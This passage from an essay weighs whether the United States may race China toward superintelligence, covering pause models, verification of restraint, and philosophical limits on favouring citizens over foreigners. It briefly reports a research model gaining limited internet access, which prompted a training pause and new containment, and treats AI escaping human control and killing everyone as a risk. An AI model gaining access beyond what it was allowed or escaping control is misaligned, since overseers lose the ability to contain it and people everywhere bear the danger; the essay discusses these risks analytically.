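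More uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive, because neither state can be confident that rushing would bring victory. If the uncertainty in the model doubles, the figures of 61 and 90 per cent fall to about 43 and 68. A state that is already ahead also gains less by racing, so it should pause at a lower level of fear than the state behind it. But if the gap is large, the state behind may race while the leader pauses. A lead therefore gives the United States a reason to be careful, but doesn't guarantee that China will also be careful.

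Roussel and colleagues' model probably makes pausing look too good, because they assume that a pause removes the risk of catastrophe entirely. If engineers still didn't know how to control superintelligence after a pause, pausing would be worth less. They also assume that the race ends as soon as one side wins, but the loser might still build a dangerous system of its own.

### A rival that races anyway

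The most common reply to all these arguments is that China will race whatever the United States does. Critics of a ban on superintelligence, whom Roussel and colleagues discuss, point to Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced more than $53 billion of investment and a plan to develop superintelligence.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think a race could harm Americans in three ways, because the United States could lose it, start a war, or help to create AI that nobody can control. They also doubt that China is racing. At least in public, its government doesn't talk or behave as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They add that the United States hasn't consistently behaved like a racer either, since it has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under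 certain conditions.

China's public behaviour is only weak evidence about what it may be doing in secret. But what it does probably depends partly on what Americans do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races can convince its rival that it has to race as well, so predicting that a race is inevitable may help to cause one. An American official therefore can't treat China's decision as fixed. Even if racing would be safer whichever choice China made, it may make China more likely to make the worse one.

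This reply loses its force if China will race no matter what the United States does. American officials could then reasonably try to avoid falling decisively behind, but they would still have reason not to add dangers through their own haste. They could also share what they learn about controlling AI. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about technology that hinders the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Americans were safer if Soviet officers couldn't launch missiles without permission, just as they are safer now if Chinese companies don't lose control of their AI systems. Some methods of control also make AI more useful, so sharing them could help China catch up, but even a government that cared only about Americans might decide that the added safety was worth that risk.

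### Restraint that is hard to check

Abraham and colleagues think that even two governments that want to cooperate are likely to fail if neither can check on the other.

Katzke and Futerman reply that checks don't have to be perfect. They score mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2, a mutual race at 1, and holding back alone at 0. With these scores, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. With the final scores in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the threshold is 33 per cent. The scores are invented, so the percentages are only illustrative. If holding back alone scored -20 on Katzke and Futerman's scale, because domination would be a disaster, the threshold would rise to 72 per cent. So the more people fear domination, the more reliable the checks they need.

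An agreement on superintelligence may be easier to verify than one on AI in general. Armies, hospitals and banks all use AI, and inspecting every use would expose many secrets. A project to build superintelligence would probably need enormous data centres that satellites can see. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the computers that train the most powerful systems apart from those that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit the training computers without learning about the military ones. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and chips that report how people use them could catch some of what satellites miss.

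These methods may not work for long. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware. Satellites also can't show what runs inside a building, so a government might make secret progress in known data centres. An agreement between two governments wouldn't bind everyone else, either. A 2020 survey found 72 projects to develop AGI in 37 countries, though few of those countries have the computing power to compete with the United States and China.

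Diplomacy in 2026 did little to remove these doubts. Neither Trump nor Xi can learn what the other's laboratories are doing just from a meeting. On 30 November, the office of Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. China and the United States both belong to the G20, as do countries such as Brazil that a race would endanger without their consent. Disclosure and independent checks could help rivals trust each other, provided that they cover the most advanced projects. A general declaration that humans should stay in control would help much less, because a government could sign it and go on racing.

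### What a delay buys

Supporters of speed also argue that slowing down achieves little. Researchers may need more capable AI to learn how to control it, so a delay could hold up safety research too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that better AI can help safety research, but they also want time, for two reasons. If companies develop AI twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation before the next one replaces it. And tests for dangerous behaviour are of little use if nobody can stop when a system fails them. Technical progress also can't replace the work of legislatures and diplomats, who have to decide who may use a powerful system and persuade the loser of a race not to start a war. That work doesn't speed up when AI development does.

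Two American companies slowed down in the autumn of 2026 without waiting for China. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Amodei announced on 30 November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what people intend).

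Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which studies how advanced AI might develop, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is a small fraction of six weeks, presumably in part because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and other companies haven't stopped. The estimate casts serious doubt on the hope that one company's pause will give governments time to prepare.

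This is also a problem for people who think such pauses let China win. If a pause delays dangerous capabilities by only a few days, it probably does little to reduce a US lead that has averaged seven months. A critic can't consistently argue both that the delay is too short to matter and that it is dangerously long.

The value of a pause also depends on what it achieves. OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days and ended with better ways of containing and stopping its models. If those measures prevent one serious escape, Americans will be safer even if the next generation of AI arrives on almost the same date. The pause also shows that a company can find it worthwhile to stop while its rivals continue, at least briefly and after a scare. It doesn't show that a government would accept a year-long pause, in which it would lose far more ground if China kept going.

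Most of the models leave out this difference because they let each country choose only between racing and holding back. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third choice, to keep developing AI but put more effort into safety. For the United States, the first few weeks of extra testing would probably reduce security only slightly and could reveal the most obvious faults. Each further month would shrink the lead more and might reveal less. An official who wants to protect Americans could accept delays until another month would increase the danger from China more than it reduced the danger from American laboratories.

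## How much extra weight citizens' interests can carry against a worldwide risk

An official who judges an AI race only by its effects on Americans ignores about 96 per cent of the people it endangers. Under PRIORITY, the premise that a government may prefer its citizens' interests to those of foreigners, she may count Americans for more, but she still has to decide how much more. We can express her answer as a partiality multiplier, which is how many times as much a compatriot's interest counts as a foreigner's equal interest.

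There are at least four ways to combine duties to citizens with duties to everyone, and two invented cases help to compare them. In the rescue case, a US navy helicopter can reach only one of two rooftops before a flood covers both. One American is on the first roof and five foreigners are on the second. Even Davis, who thinks national ties matter only in some situations, could let nationality count here, because the navy is an institution that Americans share.

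In the power grid case, the US government could put a powerful but poorly understood AI system in charge of defending the country's electricity supply. The system would save 20,000 Americans from the effects of cyberattacks, but it would have a one in 100,000 chance of escaping human control and killing everyone on earth. If there are 340 million Americans and 23 times as many foreigners, the expected loss from that risk is 3,400 American lives and 78,200 foreign ones. Americans would have an expected net gain of 16,600 lives, while foreigners would get no benefit to offset their expected loss.

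### A fixed multiplier

According to *Cosmopolitan respect and patriotic concern* (2009), most people in rich countries think that when they vote on tax-funded aid, they should show much more concern for compatriots' needs than for foreigners' needs.

Samuel Scheffler proposed a multiplier for individuals in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). If morality always required us to do whatever had the best results overall, a woman would have to give up her life to save two strangers. Scheffler thought this ignored that people naturally care more about their own lives and projects than an impartial observer would. He would let each person give her own good extra weight, up to a limit. *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a limit of perhaps ten times as much.

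Suppose we apply a multiplier of ten to compatriots, although Scheffler was not writing about governments. The helicopter crew may then rescue the American, who counts as ten people against five. The government may also switch on the AI system, because 16,600 American lives count as 166,000, more than twice the number of foreign lives at stake.

McMahan doubts that Scheffler's reasoning extends to nations. A mother may put her son first because she is his mother, not because she cares about him more. If caring more were enough, racists could defend their favouritism the same way. Scheffler's argument also supports only a permission, not a duty, so an official can't use it to show that she must put Americans first.

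Shelly Kagan raises a more damaging objection in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* If I may let two people die to save my own life, and there is no separate rule against harming people, then I may also kill two people to save it. Similarly, a multiplier of ten would let the helicopter crew take a raft from the five foreigners, and leave them to drown, if the crew needed it to reach the American. Many people who accept the rescue would be appalled by this. The power grid case is closer to taking the raft, because the government would be creating the danger to foreigners.

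### A multiplier that shrinks as more foreigners are at risk

Perhaps the US government could reasonably give an American's interests ten times the weight of a foreigner's when five foreigners are in danger, but not when billions are. The extra weight could shrink as the stakes for outsiders grow.

The closest views in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concern a person's own sacrifices, and they vary the weight for a different reason. A woman might be allowed to avoid a headache only if enduring it would benefit others less than five times as much as it would harm her. But she might be allowed to keep her legs even if losing them would benefit others almost 20 times as much as it would harm her, or her life even if the ratio were almost 30. On this view, her interests get more extra weight when she has more to lose. The risk that Americans could die in an AI race is a reason to raise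 the multiplier on their interests, but the same risk to everyone else is a reason to lower it. A person who has often wrongly favoured herself may also have less freedom to favour herself now. If that holds for countries, a rich one that has done little for foreigners should use a lower multiplier.

Suppose the multiplier is ten when a policy would kill fewer than 100 foreigners on average, and three when it would kill more than 10,000. The crew may still rescue the American, but the AI system is no longer justified, because 16,600 American lives now count as only 49,800.

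But officials could get round this rule by dividing the project into 1,000 local systems, each with a thousandth of the benefit and a thousandth of the danger. Each would save about 17 American lives on balance and cause 78 foreign deaths. With a multiplier of ten, every local system would pass, although together they would have the same effect as the rejected project.

The government could prevent this by setting the multiplier according to the worst outcome a policy might have, since any of the local systems might kill everyone. But much research has a tiny chance of ending in disaster, so Americans would get little priority in almost any decision about advanced technology, including many that are quite safe.

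### Priority up to a threshold

A government could also put its citizens first only until they are reasonably safe, as Emanuel and colleagues proposed for vaccines. In the rescue case, this threshold sensibly allows the crew to fetch the American on the roof first, because she is in mortal danger, but not to go back for her luggage while the foreigners are still waiting. If there are 5,000 foreigners on the other roof, however, the crew would also need a multiplier to decide among people who are all in mortal danger.

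In the power grid case, the answer depends on how safe Americans already are. If cyberattacks do no more damage than people used to tolerate, Americans have reached the threshold, so the government must count all lives equally and the system fails by 16,600 to 78,200. If the attacks are much worse than that, Americans get priority and the system may pass. This is an odd result, because foreigners would face the same danger from the system in both situations.

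A threshold can also give too much weight to small differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar problem for views that require people only to make things good enough. Under these views, the effort or sacrifice involved makes no difference, so someone may have no duty to improve a situation that is already good enough, even if she could do it by pressing a button. Similarly, a government slightly below its safety threshold could keep a defensive AI model at home to save one more American, even if lending it out would save thousands of people abroad.

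### A constraint

A constraint forbids certain acts before anyone compares gains with losses. McMahan and Miller both use constraints to limit what people may do to foreigners for the sake of compatriots.

A constraint against harming people allows the helicopter crew to choose the American but not to take the foreigners' raft. It also rules out the AI system, if the constraint covers a one in 100,000 chance of killing everyone. Someone has to decide which risks it covers, but that decision does not depend on how much Americans benefit. A risk that is too great to impose on foreigners when the system would save 20,000 Americans is still too great when it would save 200,000.

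### Nagel's two standpoints

In his 1979 lectures *The Limits of Objectivity*, Thomas Nagel tried to explain why people feel the pull of both impartial concern and special ties. He argued that each of us can see our life from the inside, as the person living it, and from the outside, as one life among many, and that neither view is mistaken.

Nagel imagines a man in hospital with severe burns who hears the patient in the next bed groaning. The man has a reason to want his neighbour to get a painkiller, because pain is awful whoever feels it. Everyone shares this reason, which makes it agent-neutral. Nagel thinks such reasons can be demanding. If two injured people have only one dose of painkiller, its owner should give it to the other person if that person is in much worse pain.

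Other reasons depend on what a person has chosen to care about. Someone who longs to play all the Beethoven sonatas by heart has a reason to practise, but her neighbours have little reason to care whether she succeeds. Such reasons are agent-relative, and so are reasons that come from personal ties. Nagel doesn't apply this distinction to national aims, but it is useful for sorting them. Safety from violent death is like relief from pain, so an American official has some reason to want it for Kenyans too. A wish to lead the world in AI is more like the pianist's ambition, because it may give Americans a reason to work hard but gives Kenyans no reason to put up with danger.

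Nagel also discusses reasons not to mistreat people, which limit what we may do for ourselves and for the general good. In his example, a driver who has crashed on a lonely road runs to a house to get help for his badly injured friends. The old woman there is frightened and locks herself in the bathroom. He could probably make her say where her car keys are by twisting her small grandchild's arm. A sore arm is a much smaller evil than his friends not reaching a hospital, but most of us feel there is something seriously wrong with twisting it. Nagel thinks this is because the driver would be aiming at the child's pain, since he would have to twist harder if it didn't hurt enough.

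From an external standpoint, the driver should cause the smaller harm, but from his own standpoint he would be hurting a child on purpose. Nagel thinks this conflict has "no natural resolution", because both standpoints are part of us. He suggests that people could hand much of the responsibility for the general good to institutions such as the state, leaving themselves freer to live their own lives. This is awkward for an official who thinks her only job is to be loyal to Americans, since other people may be relying on her to be impartial on their behalf. But Nagel doesn't say whether a state should secure the general good for foreigners as well as its own people.

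### A limit on AI strategy

*The Strategist's Dilemma* (Cibralic, 2026), which RAND published in July, applies Nagel's distinction to American AI policy. National leaders have agent-relative obligations to protect their own citizens, but AI that could transform the world also gives them agent-neutral obligations to prevent grave harm to people of any nationality.

Cibralic argues that catastrophic and irreversible risk should limit which strategies are permissible, and that leaders may make trade-offs in favour of their citizens only within that limit. She doesn't think they should try to strike a single balance between citizens' interests and worldwide risk. So if skipping safety tests to stay ahead of China would create a catastrophic and irreversible risk, an American president could not justify it by pointing to what Americans would gain. The president could still put Americans first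 when choosing among safer policies, for instance by protecting Ohio's hospitals before Zambia's.

This limit can't rest on Nagel's account of the driver and the child. Nagel thinks such constraints cover only harm that someone intends, either as an end or as a means. Harm that people foresee but don't intend may be wrong for other reasons, but it doesn't violate the constraint. Nobody racing to build AI is trying to kill Brazilians, so Nagel's constraint wouldn't forbid even a reckless race.

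The best support for Cibralic's limit is probably that extinction is irreversible. A government that favours its citizens too much can usually change its policy later and compensate the people it has wronged, but not if everyone is dead. Even an official who cares only about Americans has a special reason to avoid extinction, because it would leave no Americans to protect.

### A rival that doesn't accept the limit

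One objection is that China may not accept such a limit. If the United States holds back while China races, the world could face a catastrophe anyway, and China would be more likely to dominate Americans.

Nagel holds that a constraint applies to what each person does, not just to what happens. The driver in his example can't excuse twisting a child's arm by saying that someone else would have done it. But Nagel accepts that strong enough agent-neutral reasons can override a constraint, and preventing a much greater catastrophe would surely be such a reason.

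Cibralic's limit concerns catastrophic risk itself, so China's behaviour may matter more directly. Suppose Chinese racing creates a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a careful American effort would cut the risk to 2 per cent, perhaps by giving American companies time to make their systems safe, that effort might be within the limit. If American racing would raise the risk to 5 per cent, China's recklessness would not justify the extra two points. The official has to show that racing makes a catastrophe less likely, not just that it makes Chinese domination less likely.

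### How large the multiplier would have to be

Someone who prefers a multiplier to a constraint can work out how large it would have to be to justify an AI race. The calculation below is only an illustration, and it makes these assumptions:

- Racing adds *r* to the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone.
- Racing takes *s* off the chance that a rival will dominate the United States. Both figures already allow for how the rival would respond.
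- Domination by the rival would cost each American a fraction *h* of what death would.
- Foreigners are indifferent to who dominates.
- There are 23 foreigners for every American.
- A risk counts in proportion to its probability, and people not yet born don't count.

Each American gains *sh* from the lower chance of domination and loses *r* from the higher chance of death. Each foreigner just loses *r*, so foreigners together lose 23*r* for every American. If *m* is the multiplier, racing passes only if

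*m*(*sh* - *r*) > 23*r*, or *m* > 23*r* / (*sh* - *r*).

Suppose racing makes domination 5 percentage points less likely, and Americans consider domination half as bad as death. Racing is then worth as much to each American as a 2.5-point cut in their chance of dying. The table shows the multiplier on Americans' interests needed to justify racing at different levels of added risk. The last column drops the assumption that foreigners are indifferent.

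| Added chance of catastrophe | If foreigners are indifferent | If each foreigner considers the rival's rule a tenth as bad as death |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1 | none needed |
| 0.5% | about 6 | none needed |
| 1% | about 15 | about 8 |
| 1.5% | about 35 | 23 |
| 2% | 92 | 69 |
| 2.5% or more | no multiplier is enough | no multiplier is enough |

If racing adds only 0.1 per cent to the danger, it can be justified even if everyone's interests count about equally. At 1 per cent, justifying it requires a multiplier that would also let the helicopter crew save one American and leave 15 foreigners to drown. At 2 per cent, the crew could leave almost 92. Hardly anyone is that partial to a compatriot she has never met, and Scheffler's figure of ten was the weight a person may give her own good.

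With Americans' interests weighted ten times as heavily as other people's, racing is justified only if it adds less than about 0.76 per cent to the danger of catastrophe. Increasing the weight to 1,000 times raises that limit only to about 2.44 per cent. At 2.5 per cent, Americans lose as much from the added danger as they gain from the lower chance of domination, so giving their interests more weight can't justify racing.

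The results depend heavily on how bad domination would be. If it were as bad as death, the multipliers needed at added risks of 1 and 2 per cent would fall to about 6 and 15. If it were only a fifth as bad, no multiplier would justify racing at 1 per cent. Small errors in the estimated risk matter too, because the multiplier needed rises from 92 at 2 per cent to 552 at 2.4 per cent, and nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that precisely.

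### When foreigners fear the rival too

Many foreigners wouldn't be indifferent. Most people in Taiwan, for example, would probably rather live in a world dominated by the United States than in one dominated by China. Let *g* be how much worse the average foreigner would find the rival's rule than what racing would bring instead, as a fraction of the harm of death. The multiplier then has to exceed 23(*r* - *sg*) / (*sh* - *r*).

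The last column of the table sets *g* to 0.1, which makes racing easier to justify, but at a 2 per cent risk it still needs a multiplier of 69. If foreigners feared the rival's rule as much as Americans did, racing would be justified without any multiplier at every level of risk below 2.5 per cent. An official could then defend it as best for the whole world, without appealing to special obligations.

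An American who favours racing can't assume that foreigners share her fear of Chinese domination. About four of every 23 foreigners are Chinese. Suppose racing replaces possible Chinese domination with possible American domination. Chinese people would find American domination worse by half the harm of death, while the other 19 foreigners would find it better by a tenth of that harm. The losses to Chinese people would slightly outweigh the gains to the others. At an added risk of 1 per cent, she could justify racing only by giving Americans' interests about 16 times the weight of foreigners', almost the same as when all foreigners were indifferent. She may be reluctant to count Chinese people's dislike of American rule, but her case for racing depends on counting Americans' dislike of Chinese rule.

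### Why a constraint rules out the calculation

Someone who accepts Cibralic's limit could agree with every number here and still reject the calculation, because it lets the United States risk killing everyone if its own citizens gain enough. Suppose that racing made domination 20 points less likely, that domination was as bad as death, and that foreigners were indifferent to it. A multiplier of eight would then justify racing even if it added 5 percentage points to the chance of human extinction, and Scheffler's figure of ten is higher still. On the constraint view, a large benefit to Americans can't make it acceptable to impose that danger on billions of people who get nothing in return and never agreed to it.

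If racing added only one in 10,000 to the chance of catastrophe and made everyone on earth much safer from tyranny, people everywhere might reasonably want the United States to go ahead, but a strict constraint would still forbid it. Nagel admits that constraints can seem "primitive, even superstitious" compared with an impartial view of what would be best.

A defender could answer that the limit should allow very small risks, or risks that the people exposed to them would accept. Governments would then have to choose a figure, and any figure will be partly arbitrary, as speed limits are. They would do better to choose it before they work out what their own citizens stand to gain, and a government that wants to race shouldn't choose it alone.
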